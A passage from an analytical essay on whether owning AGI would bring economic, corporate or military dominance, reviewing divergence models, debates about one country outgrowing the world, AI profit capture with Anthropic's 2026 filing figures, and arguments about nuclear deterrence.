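The explosive runs took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. In a newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that some took only three years and that the median for runs without an explosion was about 14.5 years.

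### Why the percentages are not probabilities

These results depend heavily on the ranges, and Sytsma gave every value within a range the same chance of being drawn. Because 62.5 percent of the range for λx is positive, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs produce an intelligence explosion, and with these ranges a positive λx always makes the blocs diverge. The share of runs with an explosion therefore follows from the range for λx. It is not evidence that explosions are common, and the results do not show a roughly even chance that someone will get a hundred times richer than everyone else.

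About 78 percent of the runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs without one. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 20 percent chance, and accepts everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 percent. If they think an explosion has a 5 percent chance, the figure falls to about 9 percent.

The upper limit for λx is a rough guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after the follower copies it, which gives a limit of about 0.5. If only a twentieth remained, the limit would be about 0.1, and only a quarter of the range would be positive. The derivation is also loose because a constant speed-up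 would add the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year, whereas a positive λx makes the yearly addition grow with the gap.

Sytsma acknowledges that no evidence supports the ranges for β and ρ, and their midpoint of 0.5 already implies very strong feedback. Even so, only about one in eighteen of the runs without an explosion reached a hundredfold gap. The slower routes to dominance are possible in this model, but it gives little reason to expect them to produce a gap that large.

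### Whether a follower could act late

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits to act until it is clearly losing. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader's income first passed five times the follower's, and changed the parameters from then on.

He modeled two sets of policies. The first, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The second, ecosystem containment, uses standards, procurement rules and platform restrictions to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

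In the runs without an explosion, weak denial prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 30 percent of cases, medium denial in 68 percent and strong denial in 93 percent. Containment prevented it in only 10 to 19 percent. In the runs with an explosion, even strong denial prevented the gap in only 12 percent of cases, and where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Containment prevented the gap in fewer than 1 percent of these cases.

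The policies fail against explosions largely because they are small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the draws for λx go as high as 0.50, and the technology gap remains self-reinforcing unless λx falls to zero or below. A follower that stole the leader's models every few months might do far better than these packages suggest. But the policies cost the follower nothing in the model, which also leaves out how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader chips. The follower would need to control something the leader could not replace or buy elsewhere.

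Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the explosions, where strong denial worked in about a quarter of cases if it began early, but it fits the slower cases less well. In those cases, strong denial succeeded about as often at each of the earlier starting points, while going from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap roughly tripled the success rate.

The slower cases also don't fit his definition well. If restrictions that begin at a fivefold gap can prevent most of the hundredfold gaps, then the follower still had a feasible response when it was far behind, and the leader's advantage at that point was large but perhaps not decisive.

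### What the model leaves out

All 4,000 runs assume that AI can replace human labour in every task, so an economy can add AI workers indefinitely without running short of people. According to an appendix that relaxes this assumption, extra AI adds less to output while people still matter, but this effect disappears once AI does most of the work. It disappears only if AI and people remain fairly good substitutes. If they complement each other, as the tasks in Korinek and Suh's model do, output depends increasingly on whatever people still have to do. A leader with a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour might then produce little more than a follower with a hundred times as much.

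In the equations, a large gap is also no harder to widen than a small one. Once the conditions for divergence hold, a one-day head start would eventually become as decisive as a two-year one. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up gets easier as the gap grows, fewer cases would diverge and the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

In the model, the leader also never starts behind in anything, because φ, ξ and ψ are never negative. Real rivals may have different strengths. In the newsletter version, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma suggests that China could gain an advantage without the best models through its ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. The model does not show who would win if one bloc led in algorithms and the other in power stations and factories.

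Finally, Sytsma assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators want. This assumption probably favours the leader, since the bloc that deploys AI fastest and most widely has the most to lose if it can't control its systems.

The model leaves out almost all trade. Its two blocs make the same single product and have no explicit economic links apart from possible flows of capital. It therefore has no specialised suppliers on whom everyone depends, no third countries that buy from both blocs, and no companies in the leading bloc that would rather sell their technology abroad than protect a national lead.

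### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author, Tom Davidson, calls speculative and tentative, addresses these omissions more fully. It also starts from a different mechanism. At present, countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. With AGI and capable robots, an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce still more output and workers, so growth would accelerate.

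In Davidson's simplest version, output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The larger economy grows faster simply because it is larger, so its lead widens even if neither country copies less or innovates more. An economy 50 percent bigger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. Forethought calculates that if both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as big as its rival's.

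The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could repeat the divergence of the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest. It calls AI's future impact uncertain and focuses on what can be measured now, such as investment, performance and adoption.

Trade weakens Davidson's simple argument considerably, because the size of the whole trading bloc then matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need to produce more than half of world output before it could stop trading with the rest of the world without being outgrown.

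Davidson thinks AI could lead the United States to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, giving the United States 72 percent of the total. But this is a single precedent, and Britain never produced close to half of the world's output.

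No country makes everything it needs. Replacing foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment, for example, would be slow and expensive. Davidson replies that if cutting off trade reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of total output and could then outgrow the others. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

He finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. For example, AI would help German companies build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales and accept lower income in the short term.

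A coalition that pulls ahead could also split politically. If 51 of 100 equal partners can band together and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a single national government could hold the winners together. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He considers an American-led alliance against authoritarian states the most likely candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

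In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo thought that Davidson gave too much weight to the spread of technology. He repeated his earlier point that people copy at human speed. If the leader's AI was making progress at 100 times the normal pace, engineers elsewhere might need months to reverse-engineer a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. The leader would also have fewer human employees who could leak secrets. He thought that even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

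Davidson answered that the followers would have AI to help them copy. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months out of date would be far too slow during an explosion, and Davidson agreed this was plausible. But he added that once software progress slowed, other countries would get AI about as good, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. The leader would also need suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with a rival.

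By the end, they agreed that a leader would outgrow the rest if it held more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the software explosion ending. They disagreed about how likely that was, which depends on how quickly robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Davidson has the better case on current evidence. Software can improve within a data centre, but nobody has demonstrated anything close to an industrial base that doubles every few months.

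Whether a single company could dominate the economy also depends on how fast its physical capital grows during its lead. Davidson imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible after a software explosion, but still considered the scenario unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

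A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. According to Forethought, a country that briefly produced 90 percent of world output could claim about 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep them after others had caught up in technology. This is a serious answer to the objection that leads fade, but the country would have to build a large industry in space before the others caught up.

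### How quick is "quickly"?

Whether ten years is quick enough for the ownership claim depends on how much rivals and governments can do in that time.

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models how much income poorer countries lose if they automate ten years after the richest ones, where growth rises towards 18 percent a year. In its central case, they end up with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay. The result is easy to check, because ten years of growth at 18 percent multiplies income by about five.

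At the same growth rate, a follower would have to be 28 years behind for the gap to be a hundredfold. A country four months behind, the average lag of the best open-weight models in 2026, would be only about 6 percent poorer. So a short lead can't produce Sytsma's result unless growth is extraordinarily fast or the lead gets much longer. The gap also may not last if growth at the frontier later slows. Coefficient Giving notes that the countries behind would then grow faster for a while and catch up.

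To become a hundred times richer than a follower in ten years, a leader has to grow about 58 percentage points a year faster, on average. Even over 20 years, the difference is about 26 percentage points a year. For comparison, Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports a bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in any single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't, against $60,000 from three people who think it will. The three break even on average if they have a 20 percent chance of being right.

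Ten years would also give a follower time to build chip factories and data centres. Sytsma uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre, so a government that acted in the first year or two could have both running well before the gap reached a hundredfold in the average explosive run. Waiting for proof would be risky, because the policies he tested rarely stopped an explosion once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. In the fastest runs, which took three years, most new chip factories would open too late or only just in time.

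## Whether the owner would keep the profits

A country could pull far ahead through AI while the company that built the AI made little money. Premise 3 of the ownership claim requires the owner to keep much of the value AGI creates, which innovators have rarely managed to do. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 American businesses kept about 2.2 percent of the gain from new technology as extra profit and passed the rest on through lower prices. They captured roughly 7 percent at first, and competition then reduced that share by about a fifth each year.

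The owner could become very rich even if premise 3 is mostly false. If AGI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, 2.2 percent of that would be $220 billion a year, though chip designers and many others would also have a claim on it. Using that wealth to dominate other people would be harder, because the remaining 98 percent would make them richer too.

An economy-wide average is a poor guide to how much profit a single company with an unusual product can keep. That depends mainly on how good the alternatives to its product are.

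### How a rival limits the price

Suppose a model is worth $10,000 a year to a user and costs $500 a year to run. A company without competitors can charge almost $10,000. Then a rival offers a model that is worth $8,000 to the same user and costs the same to run. The rival can cut its price to $500 before it loses money, which would leave the user $7,500 better off. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge no more than about $2,500. If the rival's model is equally good, competition pushes both prices toward $500, and neither company earns anything toward the cost of training.

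With a million such users and a training bill of $3 billion a year, the leader's results would look like this:

| Competition | Highest price | What each user gains | Leader's income after running costs | Leader's result after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10,000 | $0 | $9.5 billion | $6.5 billion profit |
| Rival worth $8,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $2 billion | $1 billion loss |
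| Equal rival | $500 | $9,500 | $0 | $3 billion loss |

The leader can charge at most the running cost plus the difference in value between the two models. If both models improved until they were worth $100,000 and $98,000, the leader could still charge only $2,500. An AGI could therefore be extremely valuable and earn its owner very little if a second company had one nearly as good.

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, call the situation in the bottom row a commodity trap. They start from the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics in which companies selling identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. They think access to AI models fits the conditions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models of similar quality, customers can compare them on hundreds of benchmarks, and software that routes requests between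 providers makes switching easy. A company could save the $3 billion by no longer training new models, but its model would soon be worse than its competitors' models.

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily protect the owner's profits. If several companies' systems searched for better algorithms using similar chips and data, they might produce models of nearly equal quality. Prices would then fall toward running costs just as the technology became most useful, and any remaining profit would go to whoever had cheaper electricity, better chips or data that nobody else could get. This assumes the companies reach similar models at about the same time. If one got well ahead, a few months without a serious rival might be worth more to it than years of ordinary competition.

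### Whether pioneers keep their markets

People believed in the advantage of being first long before AI. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First Movers Advantages* (1988) identified three sources of it: a lead in technology, early control of scarce resources, and the cost to customers of switching to a later brand. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip*, the 1988 paper surveyed existing research and contained no new data.

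Much of that research was seriously flawed because its main database covered only companies that had survived and relied on their own accounts of whether they had been pioneers. More than half said they had been. In that data, pioneers had an average market share of about 29 percent.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) tried to identify the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories, using books and magazine articles, many written while the markets were developing. The first to sell a personal computer, for example, was MITS, in 1975. Of these pioneers, 47 percent had failed and only 11 percent still led their markets. Their average market share was 10 percent, counting failures as zero. In categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for five years.

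Companies that led during a market's early growth did far better than the pioneers, even though they entered an average of 13 years later. Only 8 percent of them failed, more than half still led when Golder and Tellis checked, and their average market share was 28 percent.

In their later review, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery object to how Golder and Tellis define some markets. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, behind 3M, but Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. AGI raises the same problem. The first company to build it would be a pioneer if AGI counts as a new product, but a late entrant if customers see it as a better version of the AI they already buy. In the second case, the early leaders in Golder and Tellis's study may be a better comparison than the pioneers, and their record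 is encouraging for the owner.

Lieberman and Montgomery also cite a study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Twelve years would be enough time for an owner to get rich, but competitors have been entering sooner. In a study of 46 major innovations, the first competitor took an average of nearly 33 years to enter around 1900, but only 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

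AI seems a particularly hard market for a pioneer to hold. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that rivals can easily leapfrog the leader when products improve quickly and customers largely agree on which is best. Both conditions describe AI models well. The median model to top Epoch AI's index stayed there for about seven weeks.

A company can survive in such a market by being first again and again. Samsung did this in memory chips. It earned high profits at the start of each generation, before competitors arrived, and spent them on developing the next. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, also put its revenue into staying ahead, but by 1980 it needed rescuing. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, use EMI as a warning to AI companies. Samsung's record suggests that a company can keep reinvesting everything if each generation earns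 back its cost before rivals catch up. With seven weeks at the top, an AI company has little time to do that.

### Profits for chipmakers and customers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the profit to bypass the companies that train models. Those companies have customers who can switch providers by editing a configuration file and suppliers who face little or no competition. In spring 2026, a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output cost $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that such cheap alternatives limit what the leading companies can charge.

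The same prices are also evidence against the claim that models are commodities. A true commodity cannot sell for 22 times the price of its substitute, so many customers must have thought Opus was worth considerably more. The comparison is imperfect, since one model may need more tokens than another to do the same job. Cheap models do limit how much the owner of a better one can charge, but in 2026 that limit was still high.

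Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument about suppliers is stronger. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, devoted about 9 percent of its 3-nanometre production to AI chips in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures they cite, expected that share to reach 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Analysts forecast that the four largest cloud companies would spend $665 billion on capital investment in 2026. Much of that money goes to Nvidia, which designs the chips, to TSMC, and to the three dominant memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

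Chipmakers were making profits well before the AI companies made any. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported net income of about $73 billion, more than half of its $130.5 billion in revenue. Nvidia and TSMC could probably charge more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies ration their output instead of raising prices because they want the market to grow and expect to profit from it later.

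Customers may keep even more of the value than suppliers do. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that uses AI to flag suspected fraud. A better model might find more suspicious returns, but officials must still justify every adverse decision and defend it on appeal. The scarce input is the customer's ability to reorganise the work. After 2009, the United States spent $27 billion on digitising medical records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. If customers' organisations limit how useful AI is, a slightly better model is worth only slightly more to them, and its maker cannot charge much extra for it.

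This reasoning applies better to today's models than to AGI as defined here. An AGI could do much of the reorganising itself, or run a new company that had no old procedures to replace. Laws and appeals would still slow a tax authority, but many businesses could change faster.

Narayanan and Kapur find a similar pattern in the history of railways, electricity, telecommunications and airlines. The companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the late-1990s boom, prices collapsed, and investors lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the low returns in railways, electricity and telecommunications mainly to regulation. If he is right, those industries are weaker evidence about AI companies, whose prices governments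 had not controlled.

Two of the six industries studied are exceptions. Cloud computing companies made it expensive for customers to leave, and TSMC outlasted nearly all its competitors in advanced chips. An AI company could, in principle, do either.

### How an AI company could keep more

Switching costs let a company charge more. If moving to the rival would cost a user $1,000 in lost work and retraining, the leader in the pricing example can charge $3,500 instead of $2,500. Against an equally good rival, it can charge $1,500 instead of $500, which adds $1 billion a year from a million users.

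Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to make it harder for customers to switch by moving "up the stack", selling finished products and services instead of bare access to a model. After two years in a company's workflows, a system has accumulated memories, documents and customised procedures that a competitor's system lacks. They think the most powerful version would be a "digital worker" that works in every team and becomes the main store of knowledge about how the company operates, which would make it very hard to replace. Anthropic released an early product of this kind, Claude Tag, in June 2026.

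Employees can also lose the skill to work without a particular product. Buyers of consulting and other services whose quality is hard to judge even afterwards may stay with a supplier they trust rather than switch to a cheaper one. Some users become attached to a model's personality, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, their protests led it to bring the model back.

Narayanan and Kapur make a good case that AI companies can escape the commodity trap, but the companies best placed to do it may be those that already had the customers before AGI. Large customers know about lock-in from decades of buying software, and many will insist on being able to move their data. Much of that data is already in systems run by companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for, so a specialist AI company has to compete with something that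 looks free.

Scale could also help the owner keep the profits. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the high fixed cost of training and the low cost of serving each extra user could concentrate the market in a few companies. A $3 billion training bill comes to $3,000 per user for a company with a million users, but $300 for one with ten million. If serving each user cost another $500, the smaller company would have to charge $3,500 to break even, while the larger one could charge $1,000 and still make a profit. Once the smaller company left the market, the larger one could raise its price.

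Rising training costs favour this outcome. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a $3 billion bill becomes about $41 billion in three years, which few companies could afford. However, some competitors are unusually rich, and Big Technology describes Google, Meta and SpaceX as insensitive to profit in this market. It expects perhaps five to seven companies at the frontier. A price war is unlikely to drive out a company that can pay for its AI from advertising.

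Scarce computing power can protect profits too. The pricing example assumes that the rival can serve every customer. If the rival has chips for only half of them, the rest can buy only from the leader, which can charge them far more than $2,500. SemiAnalysis expects AI companies to keep high margins for this reason. Narayanan and Kapur reply that new data centres and more efficient algorithms will end the shortage.

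Even while the shortage lasts, an AI company benefits only if nobody else collects the profit first. A developer that rents its chips month by month would see its rent rise along with the price of its product, while one with a long contract at an old price would keep the difference. Garicano and Saa-Requejo believe that contract prices in 2026 were far below what computing power was worth, so developers that had signed early may have profited from good purchasing as well as good models.

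### Using the model instead of selling it

An owner can also earn money from a model it never sells. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. An advertising company, for example, can use a model to target its advertisements better.

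In the pricing example, the leader receives $2,500 for something worth $10,000. If it did the work itself and sold the result, it might collect most of the $10,000. The owner of an AGI could in principle write its own software, design its own drugs and trade on its own account, and sell customers only the finished goods.

The owner would face competition in those markets too. If the rival uses its $8,000 model to write similar software, the price of software falls, and the gains go to buyers of software instead of buyers of AI. Internal use is most profitable when the owner can get something that a slightly later competitor cannot, such as a patent or a profitable trade that only one party can make. It also requires things that a model does not provide, including factories, licences and customers' trust. While chips are scarce, a chip that runs an internal project cannot serve a paying customer,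 so the project has to earn more than that customer would have paid.

By late 2026, there was little sign that unreleased models were an important source of income. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April, but CNAS links that decision to the dangerous number of security flaws the model had found. AI companies used their own models heavily for research and programming, which can save money and improve the next product but doesn't directly bring in sales. In its share prospectus, Anthropic said it expected charges based on customers' use of its models to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

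That could change quickly if a company got far enough ahead. Selling a slightly better model earns a small margin, but if the owner used that model to reach a major patent a few months before anyone else, it could profit for years. This is probably the most promising way for an owner to keep more than Nordhaus's 2 percent, and the hardest for outsiders to observe.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

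Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.59 | 16.29 |
| Operating loss | 0.55 | 2.98 | 8.06 | 0.69 |
| Net loss | 1.53 | 8.31 | 41.97 | 80.75 |

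American rules require an audit of the full-year figures in such a filing but not of the half-year ones.

Anthropic's net loss of more than $80 billion, which Nolan (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is a misleading measure of the business. About $72 billion of it came from notes and similar contracts that gave investors a claim on Anthropic's shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed these investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though the company paid out no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the half-year.

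The operating loss is more informative. In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 from operations for every dollar of revenue, a loss that includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. In the first half of 2026 it lost 4 cents per dollar. By its own adjusted measure, which leaves out about $2.3 billion of costs, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in those six months, or 10 percent of revenue.

These results are hard to reconcile with the bottom row of the pricing table. Revenue grew 14-fold in a year in which several competitors had models of similar quality and open-weight models were only months behind. Customers clearly did not regard Anthropic's product as interchangeable with the cheapest alternative. But the company's revenue has not yet produced much profit, and 55 cents of every dollar went on computing power and infrastructure, as one would expect from Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument.

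Newspapers often report AI companies' revenue as a run rate, which projects a recent month or quarter over a whole year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion for Anthropic, which leaves about $11.5 billion of its half-year revenue for the second quarter. That quarter gives a run rate of $46 billion, almost three times what Anthropic earned in the half-year, and customers had not yet paid most of it. A run rate can also be too low when a company is growing fast. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

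Forecasts of profit are even less reliable. In the spring, Anthropic told investors to expect its first operating profit, of about $559 million, in the second quarter. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite, the company expected to return to losses later in the year.

Anthropic's revenue depends on fairly few customers. The five largest supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, although Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Customers as large as the top five can demand discounts or move part of their work elsewhere. Most of them pay for what they use, so they can also reduce their spending quickly.

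Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its commitments at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power alone at roughly $800 billion. They must be counting different things, but even the lower figure is nearly ten years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. These contracts could secure scarce chips on good terms if growth continues, but if it stops, Anthropic could still owe its suppliers for chips it doesn't need.

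Other companies are making the same bet. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that investment in AI infrastructure will reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. They calculate that recovering this within five years, at a net profit margin of 5 percent, would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, up to a quarter of the world economy. That seems much too pessimistic, because it counts the data centres twice. Net profit is what remains after a company has deducted all its costs, including the cost of its data centres as they wear out. If infrastructure made up half of all costs and lasted five years, revenue of about $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion a year would cover all costs and leave the same 5 percent margin. Even $1.7 trillion is about 37 times Anthropic's second-quarter run rate.

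The industry's revenue depends on how much AI customers use as well as on the price, so falling prices alone do not determine whether it can reach such sums. If the price per token halves and customers use four times as many tokens, revenue doubles. Profit also depends on whether costs fall as fast as prices, and on whether competition forces the company to pass the savings on to customers.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic plans to become profitable through recursive self-improvement and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This reading fits the pricing example, in which profit depends on staying clearly better than the next model. It also means that investors are paying for a lead that nobody has yet.

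### Valuation and profit

A company's valuation is what investors think its future profits are worth, and it can be enormous before the company makes any profit. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some unnamed current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. That is around 280 times its adjusted net income for 2026, if the second half of the year matches the first. Anthropic would have to make $50 billion a year, more than nine times as much, to bring that multiple down to 30, which would still be expensive for most companies.

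The same investors had valued the company at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The $500 billion drop was about 30 times its revenue for the half-year, although its business could hardly have changed much in that week.

Shareholders can nevertheless turn a valuation into real wealth by selling to someone more optimistic. The founders and early investors of an AI company could become some of the richest people in history even if competition later took away most of its profits, and the buyers of their shares would then bear the loss. The company can also use a high valuation to raise money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, enough to pay for more than seven years of computing power at the rate it spent in early 2026. A company with that much money can keep training better models for a long time without making a profit, but so can any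 competitor whose investors are equally hopeful.

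## Whether AGI would give a state military and political dominance

A company worth $1.5 trillion can still be unable to force a foreign government to do anything. The ownership claim therefore depends on premise 4, that economic and technical superiority brings political power. For a state, the hardest test of that premise is war with a well-armed rival.

The best-known argument that AGI would pass this test is in Situational Awareness, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It has four steps:

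1. A lead of months becomes a large gap in capability, because an intelligence explosion could take AI from roughly human level to far above it in that time.
2. The leader puts billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons and gets through a century of military progress in less than ten years.
3. The results include superhuman hacking, swarms of drones and robot factories that build them by the billion. No conventional force can resist them.
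4. The leader can also find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival launches them, and shoot down any that it misses.

### From better AI to better weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but in a 100-hour ground war the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31.

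A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal weapons development. But a lead of four months, the average lag of the best open-weight models in 2026, would equal little more than three years, and armies rarely lose wars because their equipment is three years older than the enemy's. For four months to produce a lead of 20 to 30 years, as in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance 60 to 90 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner argues that months could be enough, partly because the first superintelligences could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before their owner had deployed them widely.

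Without that shortcut, somebody has to build the weapons, as the political scientist James Fearon stresses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Fearon expects the largest military gains to go to the country that reorganises its arms industry best, which may depend more on its government and society than on its AI. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do the building, so the speed of the military revolution he predicts depends on how fast robots and factories can multiply.

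Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would make better and faster decisions on the battlefield, but that the benefit of better decisions is limited because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Against defenders who disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time, an AGI could find the way to break through with the fewest losses, though those losses might still be heavy.

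Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and netting. The most damaging system on a battlefield also becomes the enemy's main target, so an army can use it only as fast as factories can replace it. Weisiger expects AGI to widen the gap between modern and outdated armies, but to give a smaller advantage over an advanced military without AGI.

The war in Ukraine and the Gulf War support different conclusions because Russia and Ukraine have been able to copy and counter each other's methods within months, while Iraq had no time to adapt. If AGI made one side adapt ten times as fast as the other, the Gulf War would be the better guide.

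Even then, victory in battle might not bring political control. The coalition had set out to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The United States removed him in 2003 but could not impose the government it wanted in Iraq or Afghanistan. Weisiger doubts that it failed for lack of military strength. He expects AI propaganda to make occupation harder, because people who suspect that every friendly message comes from the occupier's AI may resist more.

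### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny fraction of its wealth but is fairly safe from invasion. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

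To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent each, that rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one weapon survives and could hit a city. The attacker also could not be sure of these percentages, because nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

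The defender can also make the attacker's job harder. Fearon suggests decoys, stricter isolation of nuclear command systems from outside networks, and random code tables on paper. A colleague of his proposed moving missile submarines into lakes such as Superior and Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Hacking the command system might disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical strike or overthrow the government.

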